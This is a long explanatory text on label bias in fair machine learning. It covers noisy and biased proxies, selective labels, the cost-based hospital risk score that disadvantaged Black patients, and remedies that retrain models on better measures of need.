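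All these results assume that a person's features affect the later variable only through the earlier one. For a diagnosis, age or address can change the chance of being diagnosed only by changing the chance of being ill. This strong assumption fails in the two-clinic example if address is one of the model's inputs. It would also fail if police caught young first offenders less often than older offenders with long records. The diagrams therefore cover error that depends on group much better than error that depends on the model's features.

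### How noise hides a violation

Error rates that are equal across groups do not create a gap in a yes-or-no outcome, but they shrink the gap that an auditor sees. The gap in recorded rates equals the gap in true rates multiplied by d − f, where d is the detection rate and f is the false-record rate. Suppose people with the same score have a true risk of 0.40 in one group and 0.60 in the other. If d is 0.90 and f is 0.10, the recorded rates are 0.42 and 0.58, a gap of 16 points. If d is 0.55 and f is 0.45, the recorded rates are 0.49 and 0.51, a gap of 2 points.

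An auditor with 1,000 people per group at that score would have a standard error of about 2.2 points on the difference, so a gap of 2 points would look like chance. More data would eventually reveal the gap unless d equals f, in which case it does not appear in the records at all. A failed check against a noisy but unbiased downstream proxy is therefore stronger evidence than a pass.

Mhasawade and colleagues checked their results in simulations with 10,000 draws each, using half for training and half for testing. In the main simulation, a single feature raised the risk of the true outcome in one group and lowered it in the other. They generated three downstream proxies. Y1 was unbiased, Y2 was unbiased but noisier, and Y3 had errors that depended on group. They trained a separate model on each proxy and on the true outcome, using both the feature and the group as inputs. They tested each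 model against all four outcomes.

The model trained on Y3 satisfied sufficiency on Y3 but violated it on Y*, Y1 and Y2. The violation looked smaller on Y2 than on Y1, as expected from the arithmetic above. The model trained on the true outcome satisfied sufficiency on both unbiased proxies, Y1 and Y2, but appeared unfair on Y3. An auditor with only Y3 would therefore have approved the unfair model and rejected the fair one.

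Three further simulations combined an upstream proxy with a downstream one. When one proxy was biased, only training on that proxy produced a violation on the true outcome. When both were biased, training on either produced a violation.

The errors in the main simulation were very large. The formulas imply that Y3 recorded 50% of true negatives as positive in one group and 90% in the other. Even Y1, the cleaner unbiased proxy, recorded 50% of true negatives as positive. The results confirm the direction of the effects but give little evidence of how large they usually are.

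Mhasawade and colleagues suggest checking a score against a second proxy whose errors are unrelated to group. This also guards against trying to repair a failed check on a biased proxy by adding group membership to the model, which can widen the gap on the true outcome. But the check requires knowing that the second proxy is unbiased, which they say takes knowledge of how the data arose. They leave open how to detect a biased proxy without an unbiased one.

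### Some error rates survive and others do not

Missed cases inflate the recorded false positive rate but can leave the recorded true positive rate correct. Suppose 500 people in a group of 1,000 have a disease, and a cutoff selects 80% of the sick people and 20% of the healthy ones. Doctors never diagnose a healthy person with the disease, and they miss cases at random, so a missed case is as likely to be above the cutoff as a detected one. The table compares the true figures with those an auditor would calculate from the records.

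| Measure | True value | Recorded, 60% detection | Recorded, 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people selected | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

The recorded true positive rate is correct because the detected cases are a random sample of all cases. The recorded false positive rate is too high because the auditor counts missed cases above the cutoff as false positives. With 60% detection, the auditor adds 160 missed cases to the 100 real false positives, which gives 260 out of 700 recorded negatives, or 37%.

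The pattern reverses if the only errors are false records that fall at random on true negatives. With a false-record rate of 20%, 100 healthy people are recorded as cases. The cutoff selects 20 of them, so the recorded true positive rate falls to 420 out of 600, or 70%. The recorded false positive rate stays at 20%.

Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, prove a related result for a firm that uses flawed records to set cutoffs that maximise its profit subject to a fairness constraint. If earlier decision-makers overlooked a constant share of qualified people in the disadvantaged group, cutoffs that equalise true positive rates or selection rates in the records also equalise them in reality, but cutoffs that equalise false positive rates do not. If earlier decision-makers wrongly approved a constant share of unqualified people in the advantaged group, cutoffs that equalise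 false positive rates or selection rates in the records also equalise them in reality, but cutoffs that equalise true positive rates generally do not.

They tested this on credit scores, treating the repayment rates in the data as the truth and then lowering the recorded rates for Black borrowers. The rules for true positive rates and selection rates still worked. The gap in false positive rates grew from less than 1 point with clean data to about 4 points. Tests on income data and German credit data mostly agreed with the theory. In one exception, true positive rates in the German data stayed close after the researchers relabelled unqualified people over 30 as qualified. There were few such people, and the true positive rates were already high.

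A fairness constraint can hold while the decisions get worse. In Liao and Naghizadeh's model, overlooking qualified people in one group raises the cutoffs for both, so the firm turns away more qualified people from each group. People can also face different implicit thresholds even when true positive rates are equal.

A true positive rate can be measured accurately and still differ between groups. A model trained on records that miss cases in one group tends to give that group lower scores, so fewer of its true positives reach the cutoff. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), relabelling positives in the disadvantaged group as negatives before training affected the gap in true positive rates considerably more than under-representing the group in the training data did.

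This all assumes that cases are missed at random, which is often doubtful. Doctors may recognise severe illness more easily than mild illness, and severely ill patients probably have higher scores. Suppose that in the group with 60% detection, the cutoff selects 280 of the 300 detected cases and only 120 of the 200 missed ones. The true positive rate is still 80%, but the auditor calculates 93%.

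Fogliato and colleagues give the exact conditions under which the recorded rates are correct when error is one-sided. The recorded true positive rate is correct only if the cutoff selects missed and detected cases at the same rate. If it selects missed cases less often, the recorded rate is too high. The recorded false positive rate is correct only if the cutoff selects missed cases as often as true negatives, which would mean that the score does not distinguish between them. Both conditions can hold only if the score is useless, so with any useful score, at least one of the recorded rates is wrong whenever doctors miss cases.

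### Outcomes seen only for people selected in the past

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. If analysts record the missing outcomes as negative, as clinical datasets do with untested patients, some of those labels can be wrong. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) notes that the same problem may arise wherever potentially biased decisions determine who gets a label.

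Leaving out people with unknown outcomes avoids false negatives in the records, but it can distort error rates. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) study an institution that sets a separate cutoff for each group so that true positive rates are equal among people in its records. When the institution applies those cutoffs to everyone, the rates can differ between groups, a difference Kallus and Zhou call residual unfairness.

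Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 creditworthy applicants, half with scores above 0.7 and half below. In the first group, a lender approved 400 from each half. In the second, it approved 400 of the high scorers but only 100 of the low scorers. Within each half, its choices did not depend on score.

With a cutoff of 0.7, the lender would accept half of the creditworthy applicants in each group. In its records, however, the acceptance rate among creditworthy borrowers is 50% in the first group and 80% in the second, so the cutoff appears to favour the second group. To bring the second rate down to 50%, the lender raises that group's cutoff until it accepts only 250 of the 400 recorded high scorers. Among all applicants, the lender now accepts about 312 of the second group's 500 creditworthy high scorers, or 31% of its 1,000 creditworthy applicants. The second group, which the lender had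 already treated more harshly, now has an acceptance rate 19 points below the first group's.

Kallus and Zhou prove that the gap between the groups' true positive rates in the whole population equals the difference in how much each group's rate changes from the records to the population. They call the underlying cause "disparate benefit of the doubt". Creditworthy people from the group facing stricter screening need higher scores to enter the records, so the records make that group's creditworthy members look stronger than they are overall. In a simulated loan market with 100,000 applicants, cutoffs that equalised true positive rates in the records, at any level from 58% to 95%, further disadvantaged the disadvantaged group.

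Past selection can leave outcomes recorded for only some people, which is a different problem from recording outcomes wrongly. If selection depended only on features and group membership that the model can also use, the unrecorded outcomes are "missing at random". A model can then learn the correct risk for each combination of features and group from the selected people alone, as long as they include some people with each combination. Its scores can be calibrated to the true outcome for everyone, even though error rates calculated from the selected people are wrong. The institution can correct those rates by giving more weight to selected people who resemble those it rarely selected. This requires the features of the people it rejected, which a lender can find in old applications.

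The assumption fails if past decision-makers used relevant information that the model lacks. Guerdan and colleagues describe doctors who consult real-time test results the model doesn't receive, and social workers who learn things from phone calls. When such information affects both the decision and the outcome, selected and unselected people with identical recorded features can differ in risk. Applicants can cause the same problem by borrowing elsewhere if their other options depend on their creditworthiness.

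Kallus and Zhou also studied stop, question and frisk, a New York policy under which police stopped and searched pedestrians they suspected of crimes. They trained a model on records of stops for suspected weapon possession to predict whether a search would find nothing. They then set cutoffs for whom to stop so that 11% of innocent people in each racial group in the records would be searched, and estimated the effects of those cutoffs across the city.

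| Group | Innocent people targeted, stop records | Innocent people targeted, estimated for city |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |

A stricter rule that equalised both error rates in the records reduced these differences but did not remove them. It would have targeted 15% of innocent white people and 22% of innocent white Hispanic people in the city.

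Police data contain nothing about people whom officers did not stop, so the researchers estimated the city figures by using census data to match the racial mix in each police precinct. They assumed that, within each precinct and racial group, residents had the same distribution of all other features as people the police had stopped. This assumption is bold because those features included 30 indicators of an officer's reasons for suspicion, which are unlikely to be as common among ordinary residents. The city percentages are therefore rough, but the study shows that a rule can look fair in the stop records and be unfair in the city.

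More recent work has looked for guarantees that hold despite the missing outcomes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that equal treatment among accepted people does not imply equal treatment overall. For true positive rates, checking only accepted people is uninformative because everyone in the sample was accepted, which makes the rate 100% in every group.

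They also examine what happens when an institution uses a model to fill in the missing outcomes. If it wants to compare how many people in each group are qualified, the error in the comparison is

r₁e₁ − r₀e₀

where r is the share of a group that the institution rejected and e is the average prediction error among those people. Suppose a lender rejected 50% of one group and 20% of the other, and its model underestimates repayment by 10 points among rejected people in both. The comparison is then off by 3 points, against the group with more rejections. Equal prediction errors are therefore not enough, because the lender relies on predictions more often for one group.

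An analyst can sometimes show that a better rule exists without making assumptions about how past selection worked. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how close the groups' selection rates are. They give a test of whether an existing algorithm could offer one of the best available trade-offs between the two under some possible values of the missing outcomes. If it could not, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever those outcomes are. This could matter under American employment law, which can forbid a selection procedure if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer equally well. However, the missing data do not affect this measure of fairness, because selection rates do not depend on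 outcomes. Comparing groups' true positive rates, or their true risk at the same score, is harder because both depend on the missing outcomes.

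## The hospital risk score that was calibrated to cost but not to health

A score that predicts cost can mislead a hospital that uses it to find the sickest patients, even though insurers record what every patient costs and so no outcomes are missing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) documented such a case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They had a commercial score, the data behind it and records of the patients' later health. Outside researchers rarely get all of these, because vendors keep their algorithms private and health records are confidential.

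### Choosing patients for extra care

A large academic hospital used the score to choose patients for a "high-risk care management" programme, which gives people with complex health problems dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Such programmes are expensive, so hospitals try to reserve them for the patients who will benefit most. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply such scores to about 200 million people a year.

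The software used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year to predict the patient's total medical costs for the current year. The claims included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The software did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent background information to their primary care doctors and asked them to consider enrolment.

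The researchers studied primary care patients from 2013 to 2015 who were covered by risk-based contracts, which make hospitals bear some of the financial risk of their patients' costs. The sample included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White with no other race or ethnicity. Counting each patient once for every year of data gives 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. All the patients had insurance, 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people.

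### The same score, two outcomes

The researchers checked whether Black and White patients with the same score had the same average cost, and whether they had the same average health, in the year the score covered. They measured health mainly by the number of active chronic conditions.

| Outcome | Patients compared | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in the year | At the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
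| Cost in the year | In the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions | At the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score came close to satisfying sufficiency for cost. Black patients' costs were 3% higher than White patients' at the median score and 4% higher in the top 5% of scores. An auditor with only the cost data would have found, at most, that the score slightly underestimated Black patients' costs.

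At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients with the same score. The hospital's single cutoff therefore implicitly set a higher threshold of illness for Black patients. A comparison of selection rates would not have revealed this. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cutoff, which could look like generous treatment to anyone who did not know how much sicker they were.

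A count of conditions depends on doctors' diagnoses and may have its own errors, but test results also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. They had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculated that the blood pressure gap implies a 7.6% difference in mortality and the HbA1c gap a 30% difference.

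The programme could have distorted this comparison, because the hospital offered it based on the score and it might have improved participants' health. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before deployment, sets three requirements for the measure of need in such an audit. The measure must not derive from the training label, clinicians must be able to defend it, and it must come from outside the model's data pipeline. The test results meet the last requirement better than the count of health conditions does, because the software's inputs included diagnoses but no laboratory results.

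### Why equal costs meant unequal health

Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap was still $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses, which makes it an example of differential error in an outcome measured as an amount.

Suppose that each extra condition adds $3,000 to a patient's annual cost, and that Black patients cost $1,800 less than equally sick White patients. A Black patient with 4.6 conditions then costs $12,000, the same as a White patient with 4.0. A model that predicts both costs correctly gives the two patients the same score.

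The problem was hard to see in average costs, which were 12% higher for Black patients in the sample than for White patients ($8,442 against $7,540). But Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions (1.90 against 1.20). They also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

The study did not test why spending differed, but the researchers drew two kinds of explanation from earlier work. One is poverty, which is more common among Black patients. Even with insurance, poor patients may live far from a clinic, lack transport, be unable to leave work or children, or not know when to seek care. The other is that race affects care directly, through discrimination, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, or lower trust in medicine. Some studies trace part of that distrust to the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers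 left Black men with syphilis untreated. In a more recent trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

These explanations call for different remedies, such as better transport or changes in how doctors treat patients, but they have the same effect on a score trained on cost. Removing race from the inputs did little to prevent the disparity, because the inputs included past costs, which already reflected the lower spending. The $1,801 gap doesn't show whether hospitals overtreated White patients, undertreated Black patients or did both. The disparity at a given score depends only on the difference between the two groups' errors.

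The industry's own tests could not have exposed the problem. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it measured how accurately they predicted cost. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer explained that relying on cost is practical because many datasets contain it and analysts do not have to clean it.

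### What the 46.5% figure measures

To estimate how many places the health gap affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection with no such gap at the cutoff. They compared the number of chronic conditions of a White patient above the cutoff and a Black patient below it. If the Black patient had more, that patient took the White patient's place. They repeated this until the next two patients in line had the same number.

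At the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also raised it at every other cutoff above the median. The top 3% of the sample is about 3,000 patient-years, so the swaps would have moved roughly 860 places to Black patients.

The 46.5% figure is based on the assumption that the number of conditions is the right measure of need. The researchers also compared the conditions patients turned out to have, which a hospital would have to predict. When they trained a model to predict the number of conditions, Black patients made up only 26.7% of its highest-risk group.

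Another reason for caution is that the procedure only replaces White patients with Black patients. Suppose three White patients with 1, 2 and 5 conditions are above the cutoff. Two Black patients with 3 and 4 conditions and two White patients with 6 and 7 are below it. The swaps would give two of the three places to Black patients, but choosing the three sickest people would give all three to White patients. The real data were surely less extreme. The 46.5% figure shows how many healthier White patients ranked above sicker Black patients, but it probably overstates the share of Black patients a hospital would select by ranking everyone on health.

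### Doctors corrected little of the gap

Enrolment in the programme depended on doctors' decisions and eligibility rules as well as the score. The rules included living outside a nursing home and having continuous insurance. Only 1.3% of the sample enrolled, less than half the number who scored above the automatic cutoff.

Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. To see how much doctors' decisions had changed this share, the researchers simulated random enrolment among patients with similar scores, keeping the actual enrolment rate at each score level. The simulated group was 18.3% Black, and the difference from the real figure was not statistically significant. When they instead chose the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score level, the Black share was 26.9%. Doctors could therefore have corrected much more of the gap by choosing the sicker patients among those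 with similar scores.

The simulations left out administrative and personal factors that the data did not record, so they cannot isolate the doctors' part precisely. They also don't show how doctors would have chosen without a score. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist quoted in Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), argues that auditors should always compare algorithms with human decisions. He said his team had found, in unpublished analyses in public health, criminal justice and education, that algorithms were biased, but less so than people.

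### One hospital, and need in place of benefit

The detailed results cover only insured patients at one health system. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found bias in the same direction. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients after accounting for the score. That figure is a total, so it cannot be compared with the one-condition gap at the hospital without knowing the number of Black patients in the data.

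A deeper limitation is that the audit uses health need as the true outcome, while a hospital wants to enrol the people whom the programme would help most. Identifying them means comparing each person's health with and without the programme. Health systems avoid this difficult causal question by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and the audit relies on the same assumption. If the programme does little for some very sick patients, two groups could have equal need at the cutoff and still differ in how much they gain.

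The programme also aims partly to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this made future cost a reasonable label. But they cite evidence that such programmes do not lower costs overall. The programmes work mainly by preventing sudden declines in health that lead to emergency and hospital care, while spending on primary care and help at home rises. A patient's total cost is therefore a doubtful guide even to the savings a hospital can expect.

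### The responses of the maker and regulators

The study did not name the product, but news reports identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. According to Nature, Optum repeated the analysis and found the same results but called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because, it said, hospitals should combine the cost model with other information, most importantly the doctor's expertise. At the hospital in the study, doctors' expertise had barely changed the racial make-up of the programme.

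Optum later said in Undark's *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?* that one health system had used the algorithm incorrectly and that the algorithm was not racially biased when used to forecast costs. Obermeyer agreed about the forecasts but denied that only one hospital had misused the algorithm. He replied that everyone knew the software predicted cost and everyone was using it to predict risk. The calibration results support Optum's claim, but only for forecasting cost.

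The company and the researchers also worked on a new label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess of conditions in the company's national data by 84%. In 2019 they hoped to include such improvements in a future version.

On 25 October 2019, a day after the study appeared, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth in a letter to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. They wrote that state law forbids insurers to rely on a discriminatory algorithm, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker then asked two federal agencies and five large health companies what they were doing about such bias, as Wyden's office announced in *Wyden, Booker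 Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*.

In *How software infuses racism into U.S. health care*, an investigation for the health news site STAT, Ross (2020) counted at least half a dozen other common products that predicted costs in a similar way. None of the developers of the most widely used systems warned customers about racial disparities. In one case, the software gave a White patient a score four times that of a Black patient with very similar health problems.

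At least one vendor, Milliman (2020), wrote that it was investigating its risk models for this bias, and it tested two of them on a sample of Medicare patients. A vendor has an interest in the result of such a test, so independent tests against patients' health would be more convincing.

More than four years after the audit, Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, and that many developers still described cost predictions as measures of "health risks" or "health needs". He urged public insurance programmes to reject such descriptions and to use independent data to test what an algorithm predicts. Obermeyer disclosed that he had co-founded a company that offers such tests as a free public service.

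### Audits since 2025

Privacy rules prevented Obermeyer and colleagues from publishing the hospital's records, so they released a synthetic dataset of artificial records generated to resemble them. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this dataset in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* to examine which patients the score misjudged. Because the score predicts cost, they first fitted a curve to convert it into a predicted number of health conditions. They then sorted 48,784 patient-years into groups with similar medical histories, without using race, and compared the predicted and actual numbers of conditions on data they had set aside.

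The converted score looked accurate across all patients, predicting an average of 1.35 conditions when the actual average was 1.36, because the conversion is designed to get the average right. But it predicted 0.78 too few conditions for patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the data, and between 0.19 and 0.72 too many for the four healthier groups. The errors were worst for the patients a care programme most needs to find, the 3% with kidney disease and the most earlier conditions. The score predicted an average of 4.3 conditions for them, but they had 7.7.

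The score underestimated the number of conditions by 0.65 more for Black patients than for White patients. Modenesi and colleagues found two patterns behind this gap. First, Black patients were more often in the sickest third, where the score was too low for both races. That third included 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of White ones. Second, within that third, the score underestimated the number of conditions by 0.61 more for Black patients. Raising the score equally for everyone in the sickest third would therefore help Black patients disproportionately, but it would leave a gap between Black and White patients with similar histories.

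An audit by race alone could miss other disparities. When Modenesi and colleagues trained their own model on cost, it overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's. The commercial score's gap between the sexes was only 0.11, so choosing cost as the label does not by itself determine which groups are disadvantaged or by how much.

These results describe the synthetic records and are not an independent replication at another hospital. The synthetic records also do not link each patient's data from different years, so the margins of error leave out some of the uncertainty in the original sample.

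Medicare's risk adjustment formula predicts spending to help set what Medicare pays private health plans, so that plans do not lose money by accepting sicker patients, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Medicare Study Shows Fair Payments for Diverse Populations Are Possible* (2025). Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes a study that compared predicted with observed spending in each racial and ethnic group. The researchers also developed two algorithms that aim for fairer spending targets instead of reproducing past spending. Cost is closer to the true outcome here than in a care programme, because the formula exists to set payments. But if a group has received too little care, payments that match its past spending will give plans no extra money to make up the shortfall.

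## The case for training on a better measure

The hospital software predicted cost, as its developers intended, and did so about equally well for Black and White patients. The disparity arose because the hospital treated cost as if it were health. The most direct remedy is to train the same algorithm on a different label. Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who both worked on the hospital audit, argue that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and scale it up, and that the same problem arises in many social sectors besides health care.

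Liu and colleagues proved that ordinary training tends to bring a score close to sufficiency on whatever outcome the analyst supplies. Training on the true outcome should therefore produce a score that is roughly fair on it, without a fairness constraint or a new statistical method.

Errors in the inputs are also easier to handle than errors in the label, which Corbett-Davies and Goel call "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". Suppose police arrest Black drug sellers more often than white ones, so that past arrests exaggerate how much Black defendants have sold. A model that knows each defendant's race can learn to give past drug arrests less weight for Black defendants, as long as it is trained on an accurate outcome. It can't learn this correction if the outcome has the same flaw as the arrests.

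### Three labels in the same hospital data

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues trained three models on a random two thirds of the hospital's data. None used race as an input, and they differed only in the outcome they were trained to predict. The first model predicted a patient's total cost in the year. The second predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up.

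The researchers then used the remaining third of the data to examine patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores. The table shows the share of each outcome those patients accounted for.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black share of top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
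| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was most accurate on the outcome it was trained on but predicted the other two fairly well. The model trained on conditions still captured 41% more of the conditions than the model trained on total cost, but the Black share of the top group varied much more, from 14.1% to 26.7%. A developer who compared the labels only on accuracy could easily have treated the choice as a technical detail.

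The health label is preferable because separate evidence, from blood pressure and other test results, shows that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same commercial score. A higher Black share does not by itself show that a label is better, since a label that overcounted Black patients' illnesses would also raise it.

A hospital can calculate avoidable cost from the same bills, yet training on it raised the Black share of the top group by half. Obermeyer and colleagues consider it a reasonable label because care programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies. But it may have its own errors. A patient who can't get a primary care appointment may go to an emergency department instead, so avoidable cost partly measures poor access to care.

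The researchers also simulated filling the programme with 1.3% of the sample, its actual size. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions, instead of the highest predicted cost, raised the share who were Black from 17.2% to 29.2%. The chosen patients' share of all chronic conditions rose from 4.7% to 7.6%, while their share of all costs fell from 10.0% to 6.7%. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite the study as showing that a more direct measure of need can improve both accuracy and equity. That is true if the hospital wants to find the sickest patients, but if it wants to find the most expensive ones, the change would leave it with patients who account for a third less spending.

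### The manufacturer's 84% reduction

The researchers and the manufacturer ran a larger test on the manufacturer's national data, which covered almost 3.7 million patients. They kept the existing sample, inputs and training process, but replaced future cost as the label with an index that combined health and cost. At the same risk score, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients under the old label and 7,758 more under the new one, a reduction of 84%.

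A label that still contains cost will usually leave part of the gap. Take the earlier example in which each condition adds $3,000 to a patient's annual cost, and Black patients cost $1,800 less than equally sick White patients. Let H be the number of conditions and C the cost, and give health a weight of w in the new label:

Label = w × 3,000 × H + (1 − w) × C

For White patients C is 3,000 × H, and for Black patients it is 3,000 × H − 1,800. If a Black and a White patient have the same value of the label, the Black patient has

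(1 − w) × 1,800/3,000 = 0.6 × (1 − w)

more conditions. With a pure cost label the gap is 0.6 conditions. Equal weights halve it to 0.3, and it disappears only when the label contains no cost at all. A company that wants its score to predict both spending and illness must therefore decide how much of the health gap it will accept.

The 84% figure probably overstates the new label's benefit. The researchers measured the remaining gap in chronic conditions, and the new label included health, which they measured in their other experiments by counting such conditions. A model tends to look fair on the measure it was trained to predict, as the original score did on cost. Comparing the blood pressure and blood sugar of patients with the same new score would have been a more independent test.

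Even so, the gap shrank a great deal without any change to the training method. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases are "fixable", but add that producing good labels takes deep knowledge of the field and repeated experiments.

### Blood tests instead of diagnoses

Diabetes allows a cleaner comparison, because a blood test can reveal the disease in people whom no doctor has diagnosed. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used four rounds of the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, from 2011 to 2018. They studied 18,000 people aged 18 to 70 who were not pregnant and had a body mass index between 18.5 and 50. The survey tested its whole sample, so a person's result did not depend on how often they saw a doctor. That matters because Black patients visit primary care doctors less often than White patients with the same health-related attributes, according to research the paper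 cites.

The model the researchers trained on diagnoses had race and ethnicity among its inputs, so missing information about them cannot explain why it underestimated risk most for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. When the researchers trained a model on the same people and inputs, but with a label that counted either a diagnosis or a positive blood test, the systematic errors disappeared. This is close to a direct test of whether the label caused the errors.

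The effect on decisions is harder to judge. With the fuller label, 93% of Asian, 90% of Hispanic, 88% of Black and 76% of White patients had a risk above 1.5%, the level at which screening becomes worthwhile. Many of them would be far enough above this cutoff that a model trained on diagnoses would also select them. That model would miss patients whose true risk is only slightly above the cutoff, and the study does not count them.

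### Patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

Sometimes the better measure is the patient's own account. Radiologists use X-rays to grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something inside it that the grades miss. *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers* (Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues, 2018) suggested that the link between X-rays and pain may look weak because earlier analyses left out the features that best identify painful knees.

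A team that included Mullainathan and Obermeyer tested the second explanation by changing the label, according to slides from the US National Academies. They trained a neural network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient reported in that knee, instead of predicting the radiologist's grade. They trained and developed the network on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from another 1,295 people.

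On a pain scale of 100 points, Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Among knees with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for only 9% of it. Among knees with the same predicted pain, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network accounted for 43%. The pattern was similar for two other disadvantaged groups:

| Pain gap | Explained by radiologists' grades | Explained by network |
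|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 16% | 32% |
| Less and more education | 8% | 30% |

The choice of measure could affect who receives surgery. Doctors are more likely to offer a knee replacement to patients with severe grades. The researchers simulated a rule that required severe pain and a severe X-ray. Using the network's severity measure instead of the grade doubled the share of Black patients' knees that qualified, from 11% to 22%. The researchers could not test whether those patients would have benefited from surgery.

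Pain is an imperfect label for knee disease because stress and other causes outside the knee also affect it. The design limits this problem because the network was given only the X-ray, so it could not learn about causes that leave no trace there. But an X-ray might contain clues to a patient's race or income, and the network could have learned from them to predict more pain for some groups regardless of their knees. The researchers found that it still predicted pain better than the grades did within racial and socioeconomic groups. Its predictions therefore reflected more than a patient's group, but this check can't rule out that clues to group membership explain part of the 43%.

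The makeup of the training data also mattered. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on diverse datasets of the same size. A better label therefore works best when the training data include the people for whom the old measure worked poorly.

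*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, a philosophical paper that uses the knee research as its case study, considers the research novel because the researchers built the algorithm specifically to remedy a health disparity. But neither measure predicts an individual's pain well. The grades explain 10% of the variation in pain and the network explains 16%, so the result is much stronger as evidence about groups than as a guide to treating one patient.

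### When the better measure is missing or expensive

The most common objection is that data on the better measure are hard to get. Every hospital stores X-rays with radiologists' readings, but X-rays paired with patients' reports of pain are much harder to find, according to the National Academies slides. The knee researchers relied on a government-funded study that had collected both. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a 2026 review, notes that spending and visit counts remain common stand-ins for health because health is difficult to measure.

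A better measure may cost less than it seems, because an institution needs it only for the people on whom it trains and tests the model. With blood tests from 18,000 people, researchers can estimate the risk of anyone whose age, body mass index and ethnicity they know, provided the sample resembles the people they score.

In the slides for *Diagnosing Physician Error*, a talk hosted by MPOG, a research network of hospital anaesthesia departments, Obermeyer suggests that developers look for such measures by asking how they would collect the data with unlimited money, and how drug trials do it. Obermeyer criticises medical AI for copying human judgement, for example in models that learn to detect diabetic eye disease from doctors' readings, and wants it to learn "from nature, not humans".

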